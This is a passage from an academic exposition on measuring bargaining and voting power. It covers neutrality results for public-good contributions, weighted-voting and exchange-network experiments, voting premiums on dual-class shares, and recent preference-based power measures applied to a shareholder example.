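When the rivals' incomes change from 35 and 35 to 42 and 28, they still contribute 20 in total, so the agent has the same options as before. When their incomes instead change to 50 and 20, the poorer rival loses 15 but was contributing only 10, so it cannot make up the whole loss by giving less. It stops contributing and cuts its private consumption.

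Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, extended Warr's result and examined its limit. Small redistributions among contributors leave the total contribution unchanged, but larger ones change who contributes and therefore the total.

Once the set of contributors changes, concentration among the rivals helps the agent in this example. A rival gives nothing until its income exceeds the private consumption it wants, and then gives every extra unit. This response is convex, like the score in a contest with *m* = 2, so rivals with the same tastes tend to give more in total when one of them has most of the income. The agent benefits from what they give, whereas in a contest a higher total score among its rivals would hurt it.

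### How often contributions are neutral

Neutrality also requires that everyone's money buy the same amount of the public good. Suppose a unit costs one contributor 2 and another 1, and 10 of income is moved from the first to the second. At the old total, the first would contribute 5 fewer units and the second 10 more. Cornes and Hartley prove that the total then rises and that every contributor is better off, including the one who lost income, as long as the same people keep contributing.

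People must also care about the sea wall and not about the act of giving. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles 2020) describes James Andreoni's model of people who get a "warm glow" from their own contributions. In that model, moving income from one person to another raises the total contributed if and only if the recipient is the more altruistic of the two, meaning they care more about the public good relative to the glow.

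Neutrality can still hold when there are several public goods. Suppose one person contributes only to a sea wall, another to both the wall and a park, and a third only to the park. If income moves from the first person to the third, the first gives less to the wall and the third gives more to the park. The second can then shift money from the park to the wall, which keeps both totals the same. Faias and colleagues credit this result to Richard Cornes and Jun-ichi Itaya, who showed that it extends to longer chains of contributors with a shared interest in some public good.

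If there are many private goods, moving income between people who contribute nothing can also affect contributors through prices, because it can change what the non-contributors buy. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality can fail even among identical countries if each takes into account how its contribution affects the relative prices of private goods.

Andreoni also found that only the richest people contribute when the population is large. Most transfers would then involve at least one person who gives nothing, so Warr's result would not apply to them. Cornes and Hartley think the total contribution might still change very little, because the others cut back when one person gives more. If each contributor would devote half of any extra income to the public good when nobody else responded, an extra unit of income raises the total by only 1/11 in a group of 10 contributors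 and 1/101 in a group of 100. A transfer into or out of a large group of contributors therefore has little effect on the public good, but it still changes the private consumption of anyone outside the group who gains or loses income.

### Equal slopes

The neutral cases have the same mathematical structure. *When Are Nash Equilibria Independent of the Distribution of Agents' Characteristics?* (Bergstrom and Varian, 1985) describes a general theorem about equilibria that do not change when a characteristic is redistributed among the agents. Faias and colleagues note that the neutrality of voluntary contributions is a special case of this theorem.

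We can see why such results hold by supposing that agents affect one another only through the sum of their actions, *X*. Each agent's action might be a contribution to a public good or a firm's output. Suppose that an agent with resources *r*ᵢ responds to any given *X* by choosing:

*x*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ(*X*) + *b*(*X*)*r*ᵢ

At a given value of *X*, each agent's action is a linear function of its resources, with an intercept *a*ᵢ that can differ between agents and a slope *b* that must be the same for all of them. When a unit of resources passes from one rival to another, the first rival's action falls by *b* and the second's rises by the same amount. Adding up all the actions therefore gives an equation for *X* in which resources appear only as the agents' total. If that equation has only one solution, *X* does not depend on how the rivals' total is divided.

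For contributors to a public good, the slope is 1, because they contribute every extra unit of income when the total is held fixed. If their costs differ, so do their slopes, and neutrality fails. In the contest with voluntary spending and *m* = 1, the slope is 0 for all agents who can afford the equilibrium amount, because extra wealth does not make them spend more. In the market, the slope is the fraction of extra wealth that a trader spends on good X.

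Competition between firms is another example, where the relevant characteristic is a firm's cost of making one unit. Suppose three firms choose how much to produce, and the price is 100 minus their total output. Each firm's best output equals the price minus its unit cost, so every firm's response to cost has a slope of −1. If one firm has a unit cost of 20 and its two rivals have unit costs of 30 each, the price is 45 and the first firm makes a profit of 625. Changing the rivals' unit costs to 20 and 40 changes how much each rival produces but not the price or the first firm's profit.

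If the rivals' costs are 10 and 50 instead, the less efficient rival cannot cover its costs and leaves the market. The price falls to about 43.3 and the first firm's profit to about 544, although its rivals' costs still add up to 60.

The response has a threshold where a firm leaves the market, a person stops contributing to a public good, or a contestant runs out of money. It is a straight line on each side of the threshold, but the slope changes there. A redistribution that moves no rival across the threshold can therefore be neutral, while a larger one that does is not.

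A voting quota makes the response more abrupt, with a jump at the quota and no change on either side of it. Averaging over all possible quotas smooths the jumps into a straight line, which is why the division of rivals' votes did not affect the average Shapley–Shubik index.

With a fixed quota, even a small redistribution can matter. In the company, the holder of 30 votes has an index of 1/6 when its rivals have 50 and 20. If one vote moves from the smaller rival to the larger, the larger can win alone, and the holder of 30 has no power.

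## What experiments and share prices show

A shareholder whose votes could complete a majority gains from that position only if other people notice it and offer something for the votes. Those people might instead share the benefits equally, or never work out which coalitions are possible. To find out whether people do gain from a strong bargaining position, researchers give laboratory participants different numbers of votes or different trading partners and record what each person earns. They also compare the stock market prices of shares that carry different voting rights.

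### Adding a member to a committee

*Enlargement and the Balance of Power* (Montero, Sefton and Zhang, 2005) describes an experiment with 160 students at the University of Nottingham. In each of ten rounds, students bargained in small committees over how to divide 120 points, worth 3 or 4 pence each. Anyone could propose a division, and the first proposal to get enough votes took effect. The students communicated only through proposals and votes on a computer, and their roles and partners changed from round to round.

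All three kinds of committee had a strong player with three votes and two weak players with two votes each. In the veto committee, a proposal needed five votes, so it could not pass without the strong player. In the symmetric committee, it needed only four, so any two players could pass it. The enlarged committee had a fourth player with one vote, and a proposal needed five of the eight votes. The strong player could pass a proposal with either weak player, but the two weak players could also pass one with the fourth player.

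The table gives the strong player's points per round. The predictions are the strong player's index multiplied by 120.

| Committee | Shapley–Shubik prediction | Banzhaf prediction | Average over all rounds | Average over last four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | 80 | 72 | 80.6 | 91.1 |
| Symmetric | 40 | 40 | 46.2 | 47.2 |
| Enlarged | 50 | 50 | 59.7 | 68.9 |

A weak player had a smaller share of the votes in the enlarged committee than in the veto committee (1/4 compared with 2/7), but earned more on average (27.3 points compared with 19.7). The strong player also had a smaller share of the votes in the enlarged committee than in the symmetric one (3/8 compared with 3/7), but earned 13.5 points more. Both differences in earnings were statistically significant. A habit of sharing equally cannot explain them, because an equal split gives each person 40 points among three people and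 30 among four.

The strong player's gain is the more informative result because theories made different predictions about it. Both power indices are higher for the strong player in the enlarged committee than in the symmetric one, but the nucleolus, a solution that minimizes the dissatisfaction of the most dissatisfied coalition, gives the strong player 40 points in both.

The newcomer changed the bargaining without earning much itself. It averaged 5.6 points a round over the whole experiment and 0.9 in the last four rounds. The weak players joined with it to exclude the strong player in only 8 of 160 games.

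In all three committees, the usual winners were the strong player and one weak player. When these two won together, the strong player got about 60 of the 120 points in the symmetric committee and about 69 in the enlarged one. In the veto committee, it got 77 in the first round and 98 in the last. The two partners always had three and two votes, so the committees differed in whom else each partner could turn to. As Emerson's account of dependence would suggest, an alternative can improve someone's terms even if they rarely use it.

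These comparisons are imperfect versions of the fixed-total test, because the newcomer's vote adds to the rivals' total. The quota also differs. It rises from four votes to five between the symmetric and enlarged committees, and it stays at five between the veto and enlarged committees but falls from 71 to 62.5 per cent of the votes. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the claim that earnings simply follow vote shares, but it does not rule out a more complicated rule based on a player's own votes, the rivals' total and the quota.

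### Fairness, experience and the rules of bargaining

The indices were better at predicting which committee would favour a player than how much the player would earn. In the veto committee, the strong player averaged 80.6 points, close to the Shapley–Shubik prediction of 80, partly because the average combines lower early earnings with higher later ones. In the enlarged committee, the strong player earned significantly more than either index predicted.

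A concern for fairness seems to have reduced the effect of voting power at first. In the first round, 17 of the 48 committees divided the points equally among all their members, but only 2 did so in the last. The number of winning coalitions with no unnecessary members rose from 22 to 41 between those rounds. Montero and colleagues interpret this as students learning how the game works. Anonymity may also have made students more willing to exclude others, since people who expect to meet again might hesitate to leave one another with nothing.

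In the symmetric committee, any two players can win, but the strong player averaged 46.2 points and the weak players 36.9. People may defer to whoever has more votes, even when the extra vote is useless, but some of the differences in this committee may come from the players' labels instead. Player 2 took part in two-person equal splits more than twice as often as player 3, who had the same number of votes.

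Guerci, Hanaki and colleagues (2014), in *A methodological note on a weighted voting experiment*, repeated the experiment with variations. In some sessions people kept the same role throughout, and in some they could approve only one proposal at a time. These changes affected how often people formed winning coalitions with no unnecessary members. An index computed from votes and a quota is the same under all these procedures, so it cannot explain the differences.

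If agreements are not binding, a player with more voting power can help a coalition win, but potential partners may fear what that player will demand afterwards. An experiment by the economist Changxia Ke and co-authors confirmed that strength could even be a disadvantage when players formed a winning coalition but settled the split of the prize later, when some of them could ask to renegotiate. In the Nottingham experiment, by contrast, the winning proposal fixed everyone's points immediately.

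### Whether people learn which votes give them power

Three votes in one committee can be worth less than two in another, which people may not realise when they join one. Guerci, Hanaki and Watanabe (2015) tested whether people learn this in *Meaningful Learning in Weighted Voting Games*. Subjects repeatedly chose which of two four-member committees to join. The other three members were fictitious, and a theory of voting power determined the subject's payoff automatically, with an element of chance. Subjects learned to choose the committee with the higher expected payoff, even when they were not told what they had earned.

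This suggests that people can work out something about power from the distribution of votes, without trial and error. It does not show that bargaining would produce those payoffs, because the experimenters used the theory to set them. The Nottingham experiment did test this, because students could agree to any division they liked.

### Experiments on who can trade with whom

In experiments run by sociologists who followed Emerson, subjects have no votes, and power comes from access to trading partners. *Social Exchange Networks*, a review by Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, describes the standard design, which Karen Cook, Emerson and two colleagues developed in 1983. The experimenter randomly assigns people to positions in a network, and they can trade only with those they are connected to. Each pair bargains over how to split a fixed number of points, and neither gets anything if they don't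 agree before time runs out.

In most of these experiments, a trade with one partner prevents a trade with another. Suppose Anne can make one trade per round, with either Bill or Carol, who cannot trade with each other. Anne is then in the same position as the owner of the only left glove in a market with two owners of right gloves. If she could trade with both in the same round, Bill and Carol would not need to outbid each other, and she would lose this advantage.

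Cook and Emerson had already tested a related idea in 1978, using networks in which everyone had the same number of partners. In the balanced networks, all trades were equally valuable, and the difference in earnings between the central subject and the others became very small. In the unbalanced networks, trades with the central subject were worth more than trades among the others, and the central subject kept earning more. The experiment tested the effect of the quality of people's alternatives, not of how many owners a given stock of goods has.

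Cook and Gillmore came closer to the fixed-total test in 1984. In their three-person networks, one person was in a stronger position than the other two, who could form a coalition. When the weaker two united, they and the strong person divided the profits almost equally. We would expect a change in this direction from the glove market, where the left glove's owner has less power when one person owns both right gloves.

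The comparison is slightly weaker than it looks because the subjects chose whether to unite. Neuhofer and colleagues report that coalitions were more likely when the imbalance of power was greater, so the groups that united may have differed from those that did not in ways that also affected their earnings. An experimenter could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which pairs must bargain as one.

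There is less agreement about how to calculate power in a network. In 2008 Willer and Emanuelson compared ten theories with experimental results. The best combined a measure of network position with people's resistance to unfavourable terms. The theory that Cook and Toshio Yamagishi had developed from Emerson's idea of equal dependence came ninth. As in the voting experiments, the evidence that alternatives affect power is stronger than the evidence for any particular formula.

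The design of these experiments also limits the influence of fairness. In their 1983 study, Cook and colleagues restricted what subjects knew so that a wish for equal earnings would have less effect. The usual design also prevents a pair that reaches agreement from giving points to the person left out, whereas the students in Nottingham could propose something for everyone. Such restrictions help isolate the effect of the network, but they make the results a poor guide to groups in which everyone can see who is losing.

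How people trade also matters. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* compares binding agreements with favours that people do without knowing whether they will get anything back. The theory behind the experiment implies that people with good alternatives will use their power less when they exchange favours. The results only partly supported this.

Most theories assume that people who are repeatedly left out of exchanges will lower their demands, while those who are always included will raise theirs. Skvoretz and Zhang (1997) tested this assumption in *Actors' responses to outcomes in exchange networks* and found that responses depended on subjects' experience and the type of network. A position that gives someone power in theory may therefore earn them little until the people around them have adjusted their demands.

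### The price of a vote

Some companies issue two classes of shares, one with more votes than the other. If the shares are otherwise identical, the difference in price should reflect what investors will pay for the votes. When one class has no votes at all, the voting premium is:

premium = (price of a voting share − price of a non-voting share)/price of a non-voting share

If a company's non-voting share costs 100 and its voting share costs 110, the voting premium is 10 per cent. *The market value of differential voting rights* describes a study by Lease, McConnell and Mikkelson of 30 American companies between 1940 and 1978. They compared the month-end prices of the two share classes when both had traded on the same day. Shares with superior voting rights cost more in 26 of the companies, and the average premium was 5.4 per cent.

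Zingales (1994) reports in *The Value of the Voting Right* that the premium on voting shares in Milan was 82 per cent. The premium varied with how concentrated the votes were and with other features of ownership. Ownership alone did not explain its size, so Zingales also pointed to the private benefits of control, which are gains that whoever runs a company does not share with other shareholders. One case suggested that these benefits could easily be worth more than 60 per cent of the value of non-voting equity in Italy.

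An ordinary shareholder can profit from the private benefits of control if rivals compete to buy votes. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a contest in which each vote would bring its owner an extra 50, a voting share should cost about 5 more than a non-voting one. The premium would double if contests became twice as likely or control became twice as lucrative, even if nobody's shareholding changed.

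Zingales (1995), in *What Determines the Value of Corporate Votes?*, found support for this account in American data. Rough measures of private benefits and of the chance that a vote would be pivotal in a contest explained up to 30 per cent of the variation in the premium across companies and over time. That is substantial for such simple measures, but the figure combines both factors, so we cannot tell from it how much the division of votes contributes by itself.

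### A direct test of the Shapley–Shubik index

Rydqvist (1987), in *The Pricing of Shares with Different Voting Power*, used the oceanic version of the Shapley–Shubik index to predict premiums on the Stockholm Stock Exchange. Most daily trading is between small shareholders, so the relevant quantity is the power of a small shareholder's vote, which depends heavily on who holds the large blocks.

Suppose two large shareholders have 90 of 100 votes and small shareholders have the other 10. If the large holders have 60 and 30, the first has a majority and the small shareholders' votes are useless. If they have 45 each, a small shareholder is pivotal whenever exactly one large holder has joined before half of the small shareholders have. Each large holder is equally likely to join before or after that point, so the probability of this is 1/2. Together, the small shareholders then have half the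 power with a tenth of the votes, so each of their votes has five times the power of an average vote.

The sample covered 20 companies from 1975 to 1983 and 40 in 1984 and 1985. Rydqvist also adjusted for the difference in votes between the two classes and for the proportion of high-vote shares. The index predicted premiums, but the relationship was not statistically significant until 1983. The average premium rose from close to zero in the 1970s to about 5 per cent in the last three years of the sample.

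Rydqvist attributes the change to a sharp increase in competition for control of Swedish companies. This is plausible, because a pivotal vote is worth little if nobody is trying to win control. It also means that the index describes the effect of ownership only when people are competing for control. The larger sample from 1984 may also have made the relationship easier to detect.

### Why the premium is not a measure of power

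Estimates of what votes are worth differ greatly between methods. *The Voting Premium* (Levit, Malenko and Maug, 2026) reviews 40 studies, some of which used more than one method.

| What researchers compare | Average premium (per cent) | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Market prices of two share classes | 22.7 | 23 |
| Price per share of a large block and the market price | 20.3 | 6 |
| Takeover offers for high-vote shares and the price of the other class | 42.2 | 5 |
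| A share and an equivalent without votes, built from options | 0.20 | 5 |
| Fees for borrowing shares in order to vote | 0.02 | 3 |
| Share prices before and after the date that fixes who may vote | 0.75 | 2 |

The last three methods measure the value of votes over a year or less, while the first three include the value of votes at all future meetings. The price of a large block also covers many votes, whereas the market price reflects the value of one more vote. Because of these differences, we cannot treat a high premium in one study and a low one in another as evidence about ownership.

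Takeovers seem to account for only part of the premium. Levit and colleagues multiplied the extra amount that bidders paid for high-vote shares by how often takeovers occurred, and got about 6 per cent, compared with an average premium of about 22 per cent in the same studies. The calculation is rough, but other research has found that votes are worth most around shareholder meetings, when there may be no takeover in prospect.

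At least 18 of the 40 studies found that some feature of ownership was related to the premium. The relationship is often not a simple rise or fall. One study found that votes were worth little both when ownership was very dispersed and when one shareholder had a majority. The pivotal view predicts the low value under majority control. When ownership is very dispersed, perhaps nobody has a large enough stake to make buying influence worthwhile.

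Levit and colleagues argue that the premium is a poor measure of voting power because it depends on the value of one more vote. An owner with 51 of 100 votes controls every majority decision but has no use for a 52nd. In their model, a large shareholder can reach a similar position without a majority. Once it has bought enough shares for its own view to decide close votes, another vote is worth nothing to it, so the premium falls to zero even though the shareholder has considerable power.

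The premium was negative for some companies in 27 of the 40 studies. This can happen because high-vote shares may be harder to sell, or because low-vote shares sometimes pay a larger dividend. Levit and colleagues give another explanation, in which small shareholders expect to benefit from a large shareholder's influence and so ask a higher price for their shares. The large shareholder then buys less than it would if the shares had no votes.

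In an extension with several large shareholders, the same division of votes can produce different prices depending on what those shareholders want. The premium disappears when there are enough of them and they all want the same thing, but if they disagree enough, it rises as their views become more extreme.

### A cleaner test

Bargaining experiments could apply the fixed-total test directly. One could keep the eight votes and the quota of five from the enlarged committee, give one player three votes throughout, and change only how the other five are divided. With 120 points at stake, the Shapley–Shubik predictions would be:

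| Rivals' votes | Points predicted for the holder of 3 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 4 and 1 | 20 |
| 3 and 2 | 40 |
| 2, 2 and 1 | 50 |
| five holders of 1 | 60 |

The best comparison is between a player with 3 votes whose rivals have 4 and 1, and one with 3 votes whose rivals have 3 and 2. An equal split would give this player 40 points in both cases, and its share of the votes is also the same. Its Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices, however, are lower when the rivals have 4 and 1. If experienced players with 3 votes earned the same in both cases, this would be strong evidence against the pivotal view of bargaining power.

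In *An experimental study on learning about voting powers*, Esposito, Guerci and colleagues (2010) kept the total number of votes fixed but let two of the four members jointly choose the distribution before all four bargained. That design is suitable for studying whether people learn to choose favourable distributions. To isolate the effect of the distribution itself, the experimenter would need to assign the votes at random, because people may respond differently to an advantage that a colleague has arranged.

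Players would also need enough rounds to get used to the game, since the strong player's earnings in Nottingham settled only in the last four of ten rounds. Running the experiment both with and without information about everyone's earnings would help show how much fairness reduces the effect.

Share prices cannot provide such a controlled comparison. Even if one large shareholder sells half its votes to another and a third shareholder's stake stays the same, the sale may have happened because a contest for control was coming. The buyer may also want the company to do something different.

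## Whether power can be measured without knowing what others want

When one shareholder sells votes to another, a third shareholder's power can change because the votes are divided differently and because the buyer may want different things from the seller. The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices reflect only the change in how the votes are divided. Theorists disagree about whether a measure of power should leave out what people want.

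### The case for a priori power

According to Basteck and Lojkine's *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (2026), Felsenthal and Machover distinguish a priori power from actual power, which also depends on diplomacy, political pressure and the members' particular interests. They think these influences are too complicated to analyse in practice, especially when judging whether a voting system is fair. They also worry that anyone who takes all of them into account will end up describing what people do get rather than what they can get.

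Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler argue that power is an ability to affect outcomes, so it must be a property of the game form, which includes the rules and the available actions but not anyone's preferences. A locksmith, for example, can open a door whether or not she wants to.

But what other people want may affect what the locksmith can do. She cannot open the door if a guard would stop her from reaching it, and whether the guard would stop her depends partly on what the guard wants. The argument from ability therefore gives a good reason to ignore the agent's own preferences but a weaker one to ignore everyone else's.

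A priori power also has a practical justification. In *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, Napel and Widgrén (2004) criticise the usual indices but accept that preferences should not matter when we decide how many votes each country deserves in the Council of the European Union. An election can replace a social democratic minister with a conservative, and an outbreak of mad cow disease can change a government's views on farming and trade. A fair allocation of votes should outlast such changes. But a government that wants to estimate its influence over the next few years should use whatever it knows about the others' preferences.

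### Power and luck

Brian Barry's distinction between power and luck helps explain why theorists are wary of using preferences to measure power. Barry defines luck as getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as how much trying raises your chance of getting it. An agent has more power if it can overcome more opposition, that is, if it is decisive against a wider range of unfavourable preferences. In an example from Lukes and Haglund, if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

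If we measure power by how often people get what they want, we will count luck as power. In 1999 Bernard Steunenberg and two co-authors proposed an index based on the average distance between the outcome and what a player wants. Napel and Widgrén object that this measures success. They imagine a group of boys who vote each afternoon on what to do, after their leader makes a proposal. The leader's little brother joins them but has no vote. Because he often wants the same thing as his brother, he scores higher on the index than the boys who can vote.

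Keith Dowding avoids this problem by defining an agent's power as the probability that the agent gets what it wants if it acts, across all possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in what everyone else wants. On this definition, a change in other people's preferences can alter an agent's luck and decisiveness, but not its power.

Dowding also argues that some groups are "systematically lucky", because the structure of society gives them what they want without their having to act. His main example is capitalists, who often have no need to intervene because governments that must win the next election avoid the short-term costs of moving to socialism. If capitalists are only lucky, they will be unable to respond when someone challenges their interests.

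Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists constrain governments just by doing business, since a government's chances of re-election depend heavily on how capitalists behave. They also point out that income distribution and welfare provision differ between the Scandinavian countries and others, which suggests that political choices affect how much power capitalists have. They argue that calling capitalists' position luck leaves the history of those choices unexplained.

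We can test whether investors have power or are merely lucky by imagining that only their wishes change. If investors came to favour higher taxes, and governments then raised taxes because they no longer feared losing investment, the earlier low taxes depended on what investors wanted. Investors therefore had power, even if none of them ever lobbied a minister. If governments would have kept taxes low anyway, investors were lucky rather than powerful.

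### Voters who tend to agree

Suppose three shareholders have 30, 35 and 35 votes, and a resolution needs more than 50. Any two of them can pass it, so the holder of 30 decides the result whenever the other two disagree. If *q* is the probability that the other two vote the same way, then:

chance that the holder of 30 is decisive = 1 − *q*

If the other two vote by tossing fair coins, as in the absolute Banzhaf measure, *q* is 1/2 and the holder of 30 is decisive half the time. If they share an unknown probability of voting yes, as in the Shapley–Shubik index, they agree two-thirds of the time and the holder of 30 is decisive a third of the time. If they always agree, the holder of 30 is never decisive, although both indices still assign that voter positive power.

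Both indices therefore include an assumption about how often voters agree. Napel and Widgrén argue that votes are rarely independent in practice, because voters negotiate coalitions and have stable preferences. They accept that treating yes and no as equally likely is reasonable when we know nothing about the voters.

In *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gelman (2003) analyses voters who agree to vote as a bloc for whichever side most of them prefer. He assumes that each voter's preference is an independent coin toss and that another coin toss settles any tie. If two of three equal voters form such a bloc, the third voter's chance of being decisive falls from 1/2 to 0. Each member's chance stays at 1/2, so the members gain nothing.

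Larger blocs can benefit their members. With nine equal voters and no blocs, each voter is decisive with probability 0.273. If five form a bloc, each member is decisive with probability 0.375 and the other four voters have no power. If only three form a bloc, the probability is 0.391 for each member and 0.156 for each outsider. In every case, each outsider has one vote and the other voters have eight in total.

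People who happen to agree can have the same effect on an outsider as a bloc, though each of them may have no individual power. In Gelman's example, 90 per cent of a committee's members vote yes. Those members get what they want, but none of them could have changed the result alone.

Correlated votes also make it harder to calculate power. Gelman's formula takes the probability that a proposal passes when a voter votes yes and subtracts the probability that it passes when the same voter votes no. This works for the independent votes he considers. But if a holder of 2 votes always agrees with a holder of 98, every proposal the small holder supports passes and every one it opposes fails. The formula would give the small holder a power of 1, although changing its vote alone would never change the outcome. To separate power from luck, we need to change one agent's vote and hold everyone else's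 fixed.

Another approach is to keep an index but weight each coalition by its cohesion. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) does this in versions of the Banzhaf and Shapley indices, giving each coalition a number for how cohesive it is. This could account for parties that rarely work together, but we would need evidence about which coalitions are cohesive.

### Changing only the agent's own preferences

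Napel and Widgrén measure power by how sensitive the outcome is to an agent's behaviour or preferences. They can use other people's actual preferences without confusing power with success, because they vary the agent's preferences while keeping everyone else's fixed.

Suppose three directors choose what percentage of profits to pay as dividends. Each has one vote and wants the result to be as close as possible to their own ideal percentage. Under majority rule, the result is the middle of the three ideals. If one director, Anne, wants 40 per cent and her colleagues want 20 and 60, the result is 40. If she wanted 41 instead, the result would be 41, so her power is 1 on Napel and Widgrén's measure. If both colleagues wanted 50, the result would be 50 whatever Anne wanted, and her power would be 0.

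The same method can take account of advantages that come from procedure, which counting votes alone would miss. In one of Napel and Widgrén's examples, a chair makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal to five voters, and four must accept it. They average over ideal points that are equally likely to be anywhere on a line, with the status quo at one end. A small change in the chair's ideal point moves the outcome by 0.625 of that change on average, compared with 0.15 for a change in one voter's ideal point.

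### Swapping one agent's preferences for another's

Measuring power by the effect of a small change in preferences can miss an agent's influence. If Anne wants 10 per cent and her colleagues still want 20 and 60, the result is 20. It would also be 20 if she wanted 11, so she has no power by Napel and Widgrén's measure. Yet she could have obtained any result from 20 to 60 if she had wanted it.

Görlach and Motz (2024), in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games*, use larger changes. They replace an agent's preferences with those of another player, work out the new outcome, and compare the two outcomes by the agent's original preferences. They then divide by the difference it would make if everyone's preferences changed in the same way:

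power = average over *j* of (*V* − *V*ⱼ)/(*W* − *W*ⱼ)

*V* is the agent's utility from the actual outcome, and *V*ⱼ is its utility if it acted on *j*'s preferences. *W* is its utility if everyone shared the agent's own preferences, and *W*ⱼ if everyone shared *j*'s. All four use the agent's original utility function. The average covers the different preferences that the other players actually have.

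Suppose Anne wants 10 per cent and her utility is minus the distance between the result and 10. The result is 20, so *V* is −10. If she acted on the preferences of the colleague who wants 20, the result would not change, which contributes 0 to the average. If she acted on the preferences of the colleague who wants 60, the result would be 60 and her utility would fall to −50. This loss of 40 is 0.8 of the 50 she would lose if all three directors changed from wanting 10 to wanting 60. Her power is the average of 0 and 0.8, which is 0.4.

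Görlach and Motz prove that this is the only formula that satisfies five conditions:

- An agent has a power of 0 if changing its preferences never affects the outcome.
- An agent has a power of 1 if, given the others' actual preferences, the outcome is always what it would be if everyone shared the agent's preferences.
- If chance decides which of several games people play, an agent's power is the weighted average of its power in those games. This applies only when unanimous agreement would have the same results in each.
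- Adding more hypothetical preferences to the list that the researcher considers makes no difference.
- If a small change in preferences has the same effect in one game as a large change has in another, the agent has proportionally more power in the first game.

An agent's power under the formula can be very different from its share of the gains. In one of their examples, a player receives a whole cake with probability 0.9. Otherwise, a second player proposes a split, and both get nothing if the first rejects it. The second player proposes to keep everything and the first accepts. The first player's expected share is 0.9 of the cake, which is luck in Barry's terms, but its power is 0 because its preferences make no difference to what happens.

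An agent can even have negative power if its preferences lead to a worse outcome for it. In another example, three players want outcomes of 0, 0.5 and 1. The player who wants 0 makes an offer to the middle player, who can refuse and bargain with the player who wants 1 instead. Those two would settle on 0.75. The middle player likes 0.25 just as much as 0.75, so the first player offers 0.25 and the middle player accepts. If the third player had wanted 0.5 instead of 1, it would have settled with the middle player on 0.5, and the final outcome would also have been 0.5. That is closer to 1 than 0.25 is, so the third player's power is −0.25.

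### Counting the outcomes an agent could reach

Görlach and Motz's formula gives Anne a power of 0.4 if she wants 10 per cent and 1 if she wants 40, although she could obtain the same results in both cases. This conflicts with the idea that the locksmith's wishes do not affect what she can do.

Basteck and Lojkine's measure avoids the conflict. They hold everyone else's preferences fixed, vary the agent's over all possibilities, and call the set of resulting outcomes the agent's menu. If the directors choose whole percentages, Anne's menu contains the 41 results from 20 to 60, whatever she wants. If both colleagues want 50, it contains only one result.

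This partly answers Braham and Holler's objection. The menu describes an ability, because it includes outcomes that the agent could bring about but may not want. It also accounts for people who would obstruct the agent.

Basteck and Lojkine distinguish an agent's freedom, which concerns its own outcomes, from its power over others. Suppose three employees choose among offices *a*, *b* and *c* in turn, and the second and third both like *a* best and *c* least. The first employee can choose among three outcomes for herself but only two for the second employee, who gets *b* if the first takes *a* and gets *a* otherwise. In a vote with one result for everybody, an agent's freedom and its power over the others are the same size.

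They also find a limit to how far luck can replace freedom. Someone with no choice can be perfectly satisfied under one particular set of preferences. But if one procedure gives you a result at least as good as a second procedure does, whatever you and the others want, the first must also give you every option that the second would. Otherwise, you would do worse under the first procedure whenever the missing option was your favourite.

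These results apply only where nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. This is true of majority votes between two options, but not of many bargains and markets. Basteck and Lojkine hope others will extend the approach to cases where people change their strategies in response to one another, such as monopoly.

### Averaging over attitudes

De Luca (2025), in *Mapping Power Relations*, describes each agent's attitudes by a list of weights, one for its own payoff and one for each other agent's. A positive weight means the agent wants to help that player, and a negative weight means it wants to harm them. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so we can represent an agent's possible attitudes as points on a circle in a two-player game and on a sphere in a game with more players.

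To measure *i*'s power over *j*, De Luca changes *i* from caring only about helping *j* to caring only about harming *j*. The formula is:

power of *i* over *j* = average of (*j*'s payoff when *i* helps − *j*'s payoff when *i* harms)/(*j*'s payoff when everyone helps − *j*'s payoff when everyone harms)

The average covers every combination of attitudes the other agents could have, with all directions on the circle or sphere equally likely. De Luca also defines a local version, in which everyone else cares only about their own payoff. An agent's power over itself is the special case where *i* = *j*.

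De Luca criticises Görlach and Motz for leaving researchers to decide which preferences are relevant. This criticism has limited force because their final formula uses only preferences that the players actually have. A more serious problem is that an agent's measured power can depend on which other preferences happen to be present. De Luca's averaged measure avoids this, but it treats people as equally likely to want to help or harm themselves, which is unrealistic for most shareholders.

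### One vote measured in three ways

We can apply all three recent proposals to the company whose shareholders have 30, 35 and 35 votes. Suppose the shareholder with 30 votes and one with 35 favour a resolution, while the other opposes it. Each votes for the result it prefers, and gets a payoff of 1 if that result occurs and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | 30 votes, in favour | 35 votes, in favour | 35 votes, against |
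|---|---|---|---|
| Görlach and Motz: power | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Basteck and Lojkine: outcomes in the menu | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| De Luca: power over oneself, local version | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| De Luca: power over oneself, averaged version | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The resolution passes. Either supporter could defeat it by changing sides, but the opponent can't change the result. For the holder of 30, Görlach and Motz's *V* is 1 because the holder gets the result it wants. If the holder acted on the opponent's preferences, the resolution would fail, so *V*ⱼ is 0. *W* is also 1 and *W*ⱼ is also 0, so the holder's power is 1.

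De Luca's averaged measure uses every possible attitude of the other shareholders instead of their actual wishes. If a list of weights would lead someone to vote yes, reversing all its signs gives a list that would lead them to vote no. Each of the other two is therefore equally likely to vote either way, and they disagree half the time. In this vote, the average equals the absolute Banzhaf measure.

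Now suppose that the holder of 35 who favoured the resolution comes to oppose it. The holder of 30 has the same votes and wishes as before, and each rival has as many votes as before. But the holder of 30's power falls from 1 to 0 on Görlach and Motz's measure and on De Luca's local version, and its menu shrinks from two outcomes to one. De Luca's averaged measure stays at 1/2.

The other two proposals connect particular and average power in the same way. Görlach and Motz show that averaging their measure over suitable distributions of preferences gives the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices, once they add a rule for unanimous votes, for which their formula is undefined. Basteck and Lojkine show that the average size of an agent's menu in a two-option vote is 1 plus the agent's chance of being decisive. For the holder of 30, this average is 1½ if rivals vote by coin toss and 1⅓ if they share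 an unknown probability of voting yes.

### When dividing rivals' votes makes a difference

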